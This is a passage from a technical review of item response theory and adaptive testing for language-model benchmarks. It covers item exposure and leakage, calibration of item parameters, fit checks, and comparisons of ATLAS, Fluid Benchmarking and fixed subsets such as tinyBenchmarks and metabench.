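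*S2A3* (2026), a paper on exposure control in high-stakes tests, cites two established ways of enforcing an exposure cap. In the older method, the software selects an item but gives it only with a certain probability; otherwise it moves on to another. Test builders use simulations to set lower probabilities for items that are selected often. In the other method, before each test, the software randomly chooses which items to withhold, and it withholds overused items more often.

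Capping how often each item is used requires a larger bank. If no item may appear in more than 20% of tests and each test has 41 items, the bank needs at least 205 usable items. If most of the models have similar abilities, it needs that many items with difficulties near their level. The cap also prevents every test from starting with the same item, so at least five items must be used in the first position.

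### Leaked items

Exposure control comes from examinations in which people remember questions and pass them on. Taking a test doesn't change a language model's parameters, but the danger is that the questions later enter its training data, either because someone publishes them or because a developer keeps those sent to its servers.

Li and colleagues argue that low exposure reduces the risk of memorisation. This can be true of a private bank, but the five benchmarks they use are public, so a model's training data may include any of the questions, whether or not ATLAS has selected them.

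To reduce this risk, Zheng and colleagues used a non-public bank from China's national centre for health professions education. However, each of the 38 models they tested also answered the full bank, and they accessed the proprietary models through the developers' own services, so those companies received all 2,815 questions, though presumably without the answer key.

A few leaked items can distort an adaptive score considerably. Suppose all items have a discrimination of 1, and a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the items it receives. Each memorised answer leads to harder items, and in a long test the estimate settles where the model passes half of its items overall. At that point it passes 37.5% of the items it hasn't memorised, which means the estimate is about 0.51 too high. The stated SE does not reflect this error.

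*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) suggests that leaked items affect rankings less than scores. The effect is hard to detect, and the paper first used release dates to check whether models that could have trained on a benchmark did better on its items than their performance on other benchmarks predicted. It treated this comparison as unreliable whenever two ways of averaging the results gave opposite signs, and used a different design for its main analysis. The finding about rankings may not apply to adaptive tests, because two models that receive different items can also receive different numbers of leaked ones.

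Avoiding overlap between tests can expose more of a private bank. If an evaluator tests 20 versions of a model through its developer's service, using 41 new items each time reveals 820 questions to the developer, compared with 41 if every test uses the same items. Reuse protects the rest of the bank, but if the developer trains on those 41 items, the training affects every later score.

### Reusing items to compare two versions

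An evaluator can compare a new version of a model with the old one more precisely by giving both the same items. Similar models tend to get the same items wrong, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two typical models with accuracies near 50% answer separate sets of 164 questions, their accuracies must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they answer the same questions, 8 points are enough. If they also answer each question several times, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points.

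Repeated runs help much more in Wang's study than in Zhou and colleagues' study, which scored models individually. Most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from the choice of problems, which repetition can't reduce. When two models are compared on the same problems, much of that uncertainty cancels, and most of what remains comes from random variation in their answers. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and found that the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much error as random variation in the answers. Averaging five successive saved versions raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

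Two separate adaptive tests lose this advantage. If each has an SE of 0.3, the difference between their scores has an SE of 0.42. An evaluator can instead test the old version adaptively and then give the new version the same items. Errors in the item parameters then also partly cancel. This works best when the two versions have similar abilities, since otherwise the items will suit only one of them. Hofmann and colleagues allow any item to be reused for each saved version of a model, and their selection rule has no random element. Neighbouring versions that answer alike will therefore share many items, whereas ATLAS's random draws reduce this overlap.

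Shared items can also reveal differences that an ability score misses. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a 40-item test could not separate the abilities of 41 pairs of models on any benchmark, yet the two models in a pair typically disagreed on 1,052 items. The same study compared one online model's answers to TruthfulQA with its answers from two months earlier. The results differed on 33.6% of the items, compared with 2.0% expected from ordinary variation, which indicates that the provider had changed what it was running under the same name.

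## Estimating item parameters, and what errors in them do to the score

Every adaptive score depends on item parameters that are themselves estimates, and the stated standard error (SE) does not include the error in them. The size of this error depends on the calibration group, usually other language models, and on how the evaluator processes the group's answers.

### Collecting answers and dropping items

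The evaluator first needs each calibration model's answers to the items in the bank. For ATLAS, Li and colleagues used existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and kept only models that had answered every item. They removed the weakest models, whose near-zero scores made the fit unstable, and set aside a tenth of the rest for testing.

Near-copies of the same model add rows to the response matrix but little independent evidence. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) therefore uses 114 models chosen so that no two models' answer patterns correlate at 0.8 or more.

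The next step is to drop uninformative items. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every model gave the same answer, in most cases the correct one. ATLAS goes further and drops items that more than 95% of models pass, as well as items that have little to do with the models' total scores. The second filter uses the point-biserial correlation:

r = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] × √(p(1 − p))

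M₁ is the average total score of the models that passed the item, M₀ is the average for those that failed it, s is the standard deviation of all total scores, and p is the share of models that passed. A negative r, like a negative discrimination, may point to a wrong answer key. ATLAS drops every item with r below 0.1. Its filters together removed 44% of HellaSwag's 10,042 items and 23% of TruthfulQA's 817, but only 13 of the 1,319 in GSM8K.

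The correlation filter can also remove good items that are very hard. Suppose total scores follow a normal distribution and only the best three of 4,000 models pass an item. The item separates those three perfectly from the rest, but its r is only 0.09, so ATLAS would drop it. Testing the next generation of models might require such items.

Some wrong answer keys get past these filters. Strong models then lose the point for choosing the right answer, and a two- or three-parameter model can fit this only with low discrimination or high difficulty. High estimated difficulty is a problem because an adaptive test gives the strongest models the items that look very hard. Land and Bikel added a fourth parameter, an upper limit on the chance of success, and fitted each item once with the limit at 1 and once at 0. They ranked items by how much better the second fit was. Excluding questions with no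 single best answer, 95% of the top 200 had wrong keys, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' assessments.

### Fitting the response curves

The software has to estimate both the abilities and the item parameters from the same answers, because neither can be observed directly. The usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that abilities in the calibration group follow a standard normal distribution, then alternates between two steps.

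1. Using provisional item parameters, the software calculates how plausible each ability on a grid is for each model, given that model's answers.
2. It adds up these weights over all the models. This gives the expected number of models at each ability and the expected number of those that passed each item. It then fits a new response curve to these numbers.

The software repeats both steps until the parameters stop changing. Hofmann and colleagues instead put a prior on each parameter and use simulation to draw many plausible sets of parameters.

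Without priors, the fit can break down when the calibration group is small. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives the example of an item that divides the models perfectly by ability. Suppose the weakest model that passed has an ability of 0.5, the strongest that failed has −0.5, and the item's difficulty is 0. The formula gives each of these two models a 73% chance of its observed result if the discrimination is 2, and a 99% chance if it is 10. Raising the discrimination always improves the fit, so its estimate grows without limit. Similarly, if all the models pass an item, or all fail it, its difficulty has no finite estimate. Priors keep both estimates finite.

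### Putting separately fitted parts on one scale

Fitting a large bank at once can take too much computation. According to Li and colleagues, the computation grows with the cube of the number of items, so splitting HellaSwag's remaining 5,600 items into 50 parts should reduce it by a factor of about 2,500. But each part then has a scale with its own zero and unit.

All the models answered all the parts, so their abilities can serve to convert one scale into another. Suppose the estimated abilities have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁ on the first part, and m₂ and s₂ on the second. The conversion from the second scale to the first uses

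A = s₁ / s₂ and B = m₁ − A × m₂

The new difficulty is A × b + B and the new discrimination is a / A, while the guessing parameter stays the same. If the models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the first part, and 0.2 and 0.8 on the second, then A is 1.25 and B is −0.25. An item from the second part with b = 2 and a = 2 then has b = 2.25 and a = 1.6.

This method, called common-person linking, assumes that both parts measure the same ability. It works particularly well for language models because they can answer thousands of questions without tiring. Human examinees rarely answer every item, so links between human tests usually depend on a smaller set of shared items or people.

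### Checking the fit

Li and colleagues checked their calibration with a statistic called M₂, which compares the predicted and observed shares of models that pass each item and each pair of items. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) puts M₂ on a common scale:

RMSEA = √[(M₂ − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here N is the number of models and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of comparisons minus the number of estimated parameters. By convention, a value below 0.05 is good, up to 0.08 is acceptable and above 0.10 is poor. ATLAS's averages range from 0.044 on GSM8K to 0.069 on TruthfulQA. These averages come from the separately fitted parts, so the HellaSwag average covers only about 2% of all item pairs.

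Li and colleagues also calculated the RMSEA for two projects that use item response theory to choose fixed subsets of benchmarks. It ranged from 0.042 to 0.139 for metabench. For tinyBenchmarks it ranged from 364 to 647, which they describe as severe misfit.

Values in the hundreds more likely mean that the calculation failed. The tinyBenchmarks calibration used 395 models, so an RMSEA of 364 would require M₂ to be about 52 million times its degrees of freedom. M₂ is calculated from differences between proportions, which can't exceed 1, so a value that large probably comes from dividing by a number very close to zero. Li and colleagues point to a likely cause: the calibration tried to estimate up to 15 abilities per model from too few models. The figures are therefore not evidence of how well tinyBenchmarks fits.

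A second check tests for violations of local independence. For every model and item, the software subtracts the predicted chance of success from the scored answer. It then correlates these residuals across models for each pair of items, which gives a statistic known as Yen's Q3. After a standard adjustment, Q3 exceeded 0.2 for 0.2% of item pairs on GSM8K, about 1% on HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande, and 2.1% on TruthfulQA.

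Chance alone would almost never produce a correlation of 0.2 across thousands of models, so these pairs are dependent. With only 102 models, about 2% of independent pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance, the same share that Li and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. This check is therefore of little use when the calibration group is small.

### How many models a calibration needs

Calibration groups vary greatly in size. At the lower end, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted four parameters per item to the answers of 12 models.

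| Calibration | Test-takers | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Huang and colleagues | 12 models | 41,871 |
| Hofmann and colleagues (Fluid Benchmarking) | 102 models | six benchmarks |
| Land and Bikel | 114 models | 19,164 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | up to 192 models | 5,067 |
| Li and colleagues (ATLAS) | 3,467 to 4,680 models | 627 to 5,600 per benchmark |
| Zheng and colleagues (medical bank) | over 40,000 students | 2,815 |

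The accuracy of an item's estimated parameters depends mainly on how many different models answered it, so adding more items doesn't make up for having too few models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated groups of 25 to 1,000 models answering 100 items. From about 100 models upwards, the error in the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. By this rule, the errors with 102 models are nearly six times as large as with 3,467.

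That comparison makes ATLAS look somewhat better than it should, because many leaderboard entries are further-trained versions of the same few models. Takayama and Shimizu also note that asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a test-taker. The medical bank has the largest group by far, but its parameters describe how hard the questions are for students.

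Twelve models are very few for a four-parameter fit. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 different patterns, so on average more than ten of the 41,871 items share each pattern, and the answers give no way to distinguish items with the same pattern. Zhou, Huang and colleagues refitted their model on random subsets of the items and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the original parameters. But the same 12 models supplied the answers each time, so this test doesn't show how much the parameters would change with a different group of models.

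Two approaches from 2026 use more information from each model's answers than whether they are right or wrong. Takayama and Shimizu replace the 0 or 1 score with the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, where it is available. In their simulations, which started with 100 models scored 0 or 1, adding 50 models with such probabilities reduced the errors in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models scored 0 or 1. The size of this gain depends on their assumption that the probabilities contain little noise. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) uses which wrong option a model chose, and reports that calibration then needs fewer language models than it does with a right-or-wrong response model.

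### Why the test picks overestimated items

The maximum-information rule tends to select items with high estimated discrimination, so it selects too many items whose estimates are too high by chance. Random errors in discrimination wouldn't matter much if the test chose its items at random, because overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, all with a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability. If the calibration has a random error of 0.3 in each discrimination, the 30 highest estimates average about 1.68. A 30-item test will consist of exactly these items, and the software will report an SE of 0.22, whereas the true discriminations would give 0.37. A larger bank makes the problem worse because it contains more items with extreme errors. With 10,000 items, the top 30 estimates would average about 1.9.

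*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured this effect on real benchmarks. It randomly split the calibration models in half and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. It then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination they kept in the second. Without priors on the item parameters, the items kept an average of 28% on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, over ten random splits. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

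A discrimination that is really only 68% of its fitted value means that a well-matched item has less than half the stated information (0.68² = 0.46). At 28%, it has only 8%. The overestimate also distorts the ability estimate, because the software moves the estimate too little after each answer. If r is the share of discrimination that is real, and every item matches the current estimate, the typical error in a long test is approximately

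stated SE / √(2r − 1)

as long as r is above one half. The error is about 1.7 times the stated SE when r is 0.68 and 1.4 times when it is 0.76. If r is below one half, the estimate recovers so slowly from early mistakes that the usual rule for test length no longer holds. At 0.28, making the test four times as long reduces the error by only about a third, when it should halve it. This is a milder form of Chang and Ying's example in which ever steeper items keep the estimate from reaching the true ability.

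These figures are probably too pessimistic for a finished item bank. Each half had at most 96 models, and the final calibration used all the models. An adaptive test also has to choose items near the model's ability, so it can't always use the 25 steepest. For ATLAS's HellaSwag bank, the 1/√N rule suggests random errors about six times smaller than in a group of 96, if the models are equally independent.

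An evaluator could also select items using parameters estimated from one half of the calibration group and calculate the score using parameters estimated from the other half. A chance overestimate in the first half would then have no effect on the stated SE. However, parameters estimated from half the group are less precise.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use the Rasch model. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues fitted answers from 172 language models and found that the two- and three-parameter models predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few test-takers.

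The safety study came to the opposite conclusion. Statistical tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight of its benchmarks, although the Rasch model did better on seven under a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily. Part of the study's case for the two-parameter model is that fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. The study's split-half test shows that some of this variation is chance. But the steepest items kept most of their discrimination when the fit used priors, so some of the variation is real, and a Rasch test would lose that information.

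### Errors in difficulty

Errors in difficulty mostly average out over a test, but item selection can also turn them into a bias. Suppose true difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Among items with an estimated difficulty of 2, more have had their difficulty overestimated than underestimated, because the bank has more items towards the middle. Their true difficulties average about 1.83.

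A strong model that passes half of these items therefore gets an ability estimate of about 2 when its true ability is about 1.83. A suitable prior on difficulty reduces this error by pulling extreme difficulty estimates towards the average. Asking more items of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

### Transfer to new families and later models

Li and colleagues ran two tests on ARC to see whether item parameters hold for models outside the calibration group. First, they calibrated the items without the 321 models in the Mixtral family, whose architecture sends each piece of text through only some of the network, and then tested those models. Second, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before 1 May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The table gives the mean absolute error of the adaptive ability estimates, measured against the full bank.

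| Target SE | Random split | Mixtral models | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

The Mixtral models caused no real difficulty, but the error for later models was 31% to 50% higher than in the random split. When Li and colleagues also used the adaptive results to predict each model's accuracy on the whole benchmark, the average error rose from about 3.3 percentage points to 4.5 for both groups.

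The comparison of abilities is a lenient test, because if the short test and the full bank use the same old item parameters, an error that affects the whole bank shifts both scores equally and doesn't show up. The accuracy predictions are better evidence, because the actual accuracy doesn't depend on any item parameters. Neither experiment covers a gap as wide as the one between 2024 and 2026 models.

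Takayama and Shimizu found signs that model families do respond differently to the same items. Across more than 6,500 model entries on MMLU, they plotted each model's estimated ability against the average probability it gave to the correct answers. On questions about government and politics, the points formed several curves instead of one. Models derived from Mistral made up most of the upper curve, where models gave correct answers a higher probability on average than others with the same estimated ability. Weighting the average by item discrimination removes the difference, but this follows almost automatically from how the software estimates ability, so it doesn't show that the families respond alike.

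Item parameters estimated under one evaluation procedure can also produce biased scores under another, even for the same model. For 22 models, Takayama and Shimizu had both the probabilities given to correct options, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and right-or-wrong results from HELM, which uses different prompts. With the same item parameters, the HELM results tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap seems to come from how answers are scored. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% gets 0.6 in the Leaderboard data and usually 1 in the HELM data.

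### Items that no calibration model solved

The calibration group also limits how well a test can measure stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items no calibration model solved get effectively the same maximum difficulty. Some may be just beyond the best model and others far beyond it, but we can't tell which from the responses because every model got them all wrong.

When a new model is stronger than the whole group, the adaptive test quickly moves to these items but has no basis for ranking them by difficulty. Suppose there are 100 of them, each with an assigned difficulty of 4 and a discrimination of 1, and the new model passes half. The model's estimated ability is then about 4, with a reported SE of 0.2, the smallest possible for 100 such items. But the figure of 4 comes largely from the calibration's prior, since no model's answers showed how hard the items really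 are, and the SE doesn't include this uncertainty.

Filtering out items that no model solves, as Land and Bikel do, leaves the test with too few hard questions. But it also removes some faulty items, because an item that every model fails may have a wrong answer key.

Existing benchmarks have too few hard items for strong models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that item difficulties in 11 benchmarks rarely exceeded 1, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had estimated abilities well above 3. Under the two-parameter model, an item with b = 1 and a = 1 provides only 42% as much information about a model of ability 3 as one with b = 3 and the same a. With a = 2, the figure falls to 7%, so a test would need about 14 times as many items for the same precision. The exact positions on this scale are uncertain with only 12 models, but the medical bank had the same problem with o1.

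An item can have unusable parameters even when some models answer it correctly. In Takayama and Shimizu's calibration, 121 of 270 high-school mathematics questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. Their difficulty is undefined because the software calculates it by dividing by the discrimination. Some of these questions might be informative with a stronger calibration group.

Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the item parameters regularly with new models. Some recent studies use newer models than the leaderboard models behind ATLAS. Land and Bikel's 114 models date from 2023 to 2026 and include leading models. The safety study's 192 models include DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, but only the mini and nano versions from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Refitting changes the scale, so the evaluator has to link the old and new scales through models or items that both calibrations share.

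*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with items that at least one of its reference models passes between 20% and 80% of the time, and uses a Rasch calibration to put them on a common scale. When a new model falls outside the bank's range and has too few items near its level, the method generates new items at that level and links them to the existing scale. This addresses the shortage of hard items, but the scores of the strongest models then depend on items that few other models have answered.

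### Predicting difficulty from the text

Calibrating a new question normally means running it on every model in the calibration group, so 1,000 new questions and 172 models require generating and grading 172,000 answers. Truong and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting a question's difficulty from its wording.

Llama 3 8B, a language model, first turns each question and a short description of its benchmark into a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear formula then converts these numbers into a Rasch difficulty. The software chooses the formula's weights so that the predicted difficulties explain the observed answers as well as possible, rather than fitting them to difficulties from a separate calibration. Once the weights are set, adding a question to the bank requires no answers from the calibration group.

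Truong and colleagues tested the method on 22 datasets with 217,268 questions. On each dataset, they compared how well predicted and ordinarily calibrated difficulties separated right answers from wrong ones, and found nearly the same performance, including on held-out data. The held-out results matter most because a linear formula with 4,096 weights can fit the difficulties in a small dataset almost perfectly without generalising.

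Zhou, Huang and colleagues had less success with question text. When they replaced the arbitrary identifiers of items and models with text-based representations, the share of answers their system predicted correctly fell from 80.0% to 78.1%. They argue that similar wording doesn't imply similar measurement properties. The two results are compatible, since an identifier lets the system learn an item's parameters from previous answers to that item. New items have no previous answers, and they are the reason for predicting difficulty.

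The paper by Truong and colleagues also reports that adaptive selection needed 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach a reliability of 95%. These figures come from a different experiment, which used 200 simulated test-takers. The paper gives no comparable percentage for how much predicted difficulty reduces the work of calibration.

Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, which could in principle supply the hard items that banks lack. The difficulty of its questions missed the target by an average of 0.12 on training data and 0.15 on test data, but this difficulty was itself predicted from the text. They also gave two sets of 1,000 generated safety questions to 35 real models. For the eight models outside the calibration group, ability estimates from the generated questions correlated at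 about 0.81 with those from the original questions. The generated questions therefore measure something similar. However, existing benchmarks contain few questions that only a stronger model could answer, so a difficulty predictor trained on them is likely to make its largest errors on such questions.

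## Comparison with random samples and fixed subsets

An evaluator who only wants a shorter benchmark could skip calibration, ask 100 random questions and report the share answered correctly. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability instead of reporting accuracy, and it uses the answers so far to choose the next question. Either change could help without the other, so a proper comparison also needs a test that estimates ability from random questions.

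### The three-way comparison in Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on 467 checkpoints, or versions saved during training, of six language models with 2.8 billion to 65 billion parameters. They tested each checkpoint on ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, which gave 2,802 pairs of checkpoint and benchmark and over 13 million scored answers. None of the 102 calibration models was related to the six tested models.

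The first measure was how well a score on one benchmark predicts a checkpoint's rank on another that targets the same skill. ARC was the partner of MMLU, and HellaSwag of WinoGrande. The rank on the second benchmark always came from plain accuracy, so the ability scores had no built-in advantage. The second measure was how much the score jumps about during training. For n checkpoints with scores x₁ to xₙ, the normalised total variation is

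[n / (n − 1)] × Σ|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| / |xₙ − x₁|

A score that rises steadily gets a value of about 1. A value of 20 means the ups and downs add up to roughly 20 times the net change. Lower is better on both measures.

| Measure | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
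| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Total variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With ten items, ability scoring reduced the rank distance by 5.9 and adaptive selection by another 4.0. With 500 items, the reductions were only 0.7 and 0.1. Plain accuracy did worse with 100 items than with 50. Adding items shouldn't cause that, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

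For total variation, by contrast, most of the improvement with 50 or more items came from adaptive selection, and with 500 items ability scoring alone made the curve slightly less smooth. Adaptive scores also rose more consistently over training. With 100 items, the rank correlation between training time and score was 0.64 for accuracy on random items, 0.71 for random items scored by ability and 0.85 for the adaptive test.

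The adaptive test often gives neighbouring checkpoints the same items, which should smooth the curve. This overlap can't fully explain the curve's smoothness, though, because tinyBenchmarks gives every checkpoint the same 100 items and had a total variation of 30.5. Its rank distance was 9.8, compared with 8.7 for the adaptive test. The other fixed subset built with item response theory (IRT), metabench, averages 143 items per benchmark. It nearly matched an adaptive test of that length on rank distance (8.7 against 8.6), but its total variation was 17.9 against 5.5.

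Anchor Points clusters items and keeps one from each cluster. With 50 items, its three reported averages are identical to those for random accuracy. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the table may contain a copying error, and the Anchor Points results need checking.

Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. Using published corrections to MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues counted an average of 0.75 mislabelled items in a random test of 100 and 0.01 in an adaptive one. This is a useful side effect of preferring discriminating items, but it can explain only a small part of the difference in variation, because even the random tests averaged fewer than one mislabelled item.

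### A problem with the variation measure

Fifty adaptive items did better than accuracy on the full benchmarks, with a rank distance of 8.8 against 9.1 and a total variation of 6.5 against 23.8. The difference in total variation is less impressive than it looks, because full-benchmark accuracy had more than twice the total variation of 500 random items, even though it has no sampling error from the choice of items.

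The formula probably causes this, because it divides by the net change over training. If a model's accuracy hardly changes, the divisor is close to zero and the result can be very large. MMLU is the most likely source, since small models can stay near chance on it for most of their training. With 100 random items, the total variation was 49.7 on MMLU and at most 22.2 on any other benchmark.

Leaving out MMLU changes the conclusion about scoring. Over the other five benchmarks, the average total variation with 100 items is 13.8 for random items scored by accuracy, 17.2 for random items scored by ability and 6.0 for the adaptive test. Ability scoring on its own now makes the curves noisier, but adaptive selection keeps its advantage.

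### The dispute over IRT and variance

Madaan, Singh and colleagues had already warned about such noise in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), under the heading of a "false promise" of item response theory. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the random seed, and compared full-benchmark scores with scores from the 100-item tinyBenchmarks subsets. The table gives the typical spread between seeds, in percentage points, for the full-benchmark score, the score on the 100 items, and the estimate from the more elaborate method that comes with the subsets.

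| Benchmark | Full benchmark | 100-item score | 100-item estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

A developer who compares two sets of training data by their HellaSwag scores could easily mistake a two-point difference between seeds for a real improvement. Madaan and colleagues also ranked 70 finished models and found that the subsets reversed up to 12% of pairwise comparisons, with more reversals among the better models. They accepted that the method estimates a single model's average score fairly well, but advised against using it to compare models.

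Much of the added noise comes from asking fewer questions. If a new seed changes the result on each item independently, cutting HellaSwag from 10,042 items to 100 should multiply the spread by about ten, to 2.1 points. The same calculation gives 1.5 points for GSM8K, which has 1,319 items. Both predictions are close to the measured values, and on ARC the measured spread is smaller than predicted. A hundred random items would probably have been about as noisy, but the study compared the subsets only with full benchmarks.

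Hofmann and colleagues replied under the heading "The False False Promise of Item Response Theory". They confirmed that fixed IRT subsets can be noisy, and in their data tinyBenchmarks was noisier than 100 random items. They attributed this noise to the fixed selection, because their adaptive test used the same theory and its results varied much less.

On HellaSwag, scoring 100 random items by ability raised the total variation from 3.8 to 12.0, and choosing the items adaptively lowered it to 2.0. GSM8K and WinoGrande show the same pattern, which supports both the criticism that IRT scoring can add noise and the reply that adaptive selection more than removes it. The reply doesn't fully answer the criticism, because its results cover changes between successive checkpoints of one training run, and the criticism was about differences between runs. An adaptive test of the ten seeds would settle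 that point.

### Turning ability back into accuracy

Most published results are accuracies, so an evaluator may want to convert an ability estimate into an expected score on the full benchmark. The share of correct answers in the adaptive test is not a substitute for that score, because the software chooses items based on the model's estimated ability.

The p-IRT estimator, short for performance-IRT and introduced with tinyBenchmarks, uses the actual results for the items the model answered and the response model's predictions for the rest. If the model answered n of N items, then

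estimated accuracy = (n/N) × share correct on answered items + (1 − n/N) × average predicted chance on unanswered items

In the six-item bank from earlier, a model that has passed B and failed C has an estimated ability of 0.19. The response curves give it a 77% chance of passing A, 41% for D, 53% for E and 3% for F. Adding these 1.73 expected passes to the one already observed, the model should get 2.73 of the six items right, or 45%.

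In this example, a third of the estimate comes from real answers. In ATLAS's shortest HellaSwag tests at a target standard error (SE) of 0.1 or above, the share is under 1%, so the estimated accuracy depends almost entirely on the response curves. The tinyBenchmarks project also offers gp-IRT, which averages the p-IRT result with a weighted score on the answered items. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that gp-IRT tended to have smaller errors than p-IRT alone.

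### ATLAS against random and fixed subsets

Li and colleagues compared ATLAS with 100 random items and with the published subsets on both scales. The first table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) against full-bank ability. ATLAS stopped at an SE of 0.1, and the metabench figures are for the larger of its two published collections.

| Benchmark | ATLAS (items) | 100 random items | tinyBenchmarks (items) | metabench (items) |
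|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.155 (70) | 0.167 | 0.204 (100) | 0.152 (133) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.064 (48) | 0.103 | 0.145 (97) | 0.084 (154) |
| HellaSwag | 0.157 (41) | 0.240 | 0.198 (97) | 0.514 (93) |
| GSM8K | 0.150 (70) | 0.150 | 0.164 (100) | 0.103 (237) |
| ARC | 0.084 (89) | 0.183 | 0.172 (99) | 0.134 (145) |

ATLAS had a lower error than random sampling on four benchmarks and the same error on GSM8K, always with fewer items. Metabench did better than ATLAS on GSM8K but used more than three times as many items.

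The metabench errors on HellaSwag look like a scoring fault. The second metabench collection, with 58 items, had an MAE of 1.57. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, scoring every model as zero would give an MAE of only 0.8. Li and colleagues attribute the result to poor item coverage. A mismatch between the scales of the item parameters is a more likely cause, because uninformative items should leave estimates near the average, not far below it.

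The next table shows the error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for the same tests.

| Benchmark | ATLAS | 100 random items | tinyBenchmarks | metabench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ARC | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Here the random items gave lower errors than ATLAS on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and ARC, but the random tests were longer. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so at ATLAS's length the random tests would have errors of about 3.0 points on TruthfulQA and 3.1 on both GSM8K and ARC. ATLAS's error would then be lower on TruthfulQA, roughly equal on ARC and still higher on GSM8K.

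Li and colleagues' efficiency score multiplies a method's error by its length, both relative to a test of 100 random items. The score favours short tests, so a random test of 25 items rates as twice as efficient as one with 100, despite having about twice the error. A 30-item test has to score below about 0.55 to improve on random sampling of the same length. ATLAS's shortest tests do so on ability, with scores from 0.19 to 0.36, and on accuracy, though only narrowly on GSM8K, at 0.52.

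Even the random baseline in this experiment depends on the response model, because Li and colleagues used p-IRT for every method. This helped on TruthfulQA, where a plain average of 100 random answers would be off by about 3.7 points for a model with 50% accuracy. But it made the estimates worse on WinoGrande, where the mean error of a plain average should be at most 3.8 points, whatever the model's accuracy, and every method in the table had a larger error.

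### Is full-bank ability a fair reference?

Ability estimates from a short test and the full bank can agree and still both be wrong, because they come from the same response model. For example, when ATLAS replaced the three-parameter model with the two-parameter model on ARC, at a target SE of 0.1, the ability error fell from 0.084 to 0.076 but the accuracy error rose from 3.2 to 6.8 points, even though the tests were 50% longer. On WinoGrande, the same change reduced the accuracy error from 4.8 to 2.5 points, with nearly three times as many items.

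Longer tests also barely reduced the error. ATLAS's error on ARC was 3.4 points with 30 items and 3.2 with 89. If the error came mainly from sampling, tripling the test length would have cut it by about 40%, so most of it must come from the response curves.

Using full-bank ability as the reference, rather than full-bank accuracy, also favours adaptive selection. Suppose a bank has 50 items with a discrimination of 3 and 950 with a discrimination of 0.5, all matched to the model's ability. The 50 high-discrimination items then supply 65% of the information used to estimate full-bank ability, but only 5% of the answers counted in full-bank accuracy. An adaptive test that picks those 50 will agree closely with full-bank ability, largely because both scores depend on the same answers. A random test of 50 items would contain only two or three of them on average.

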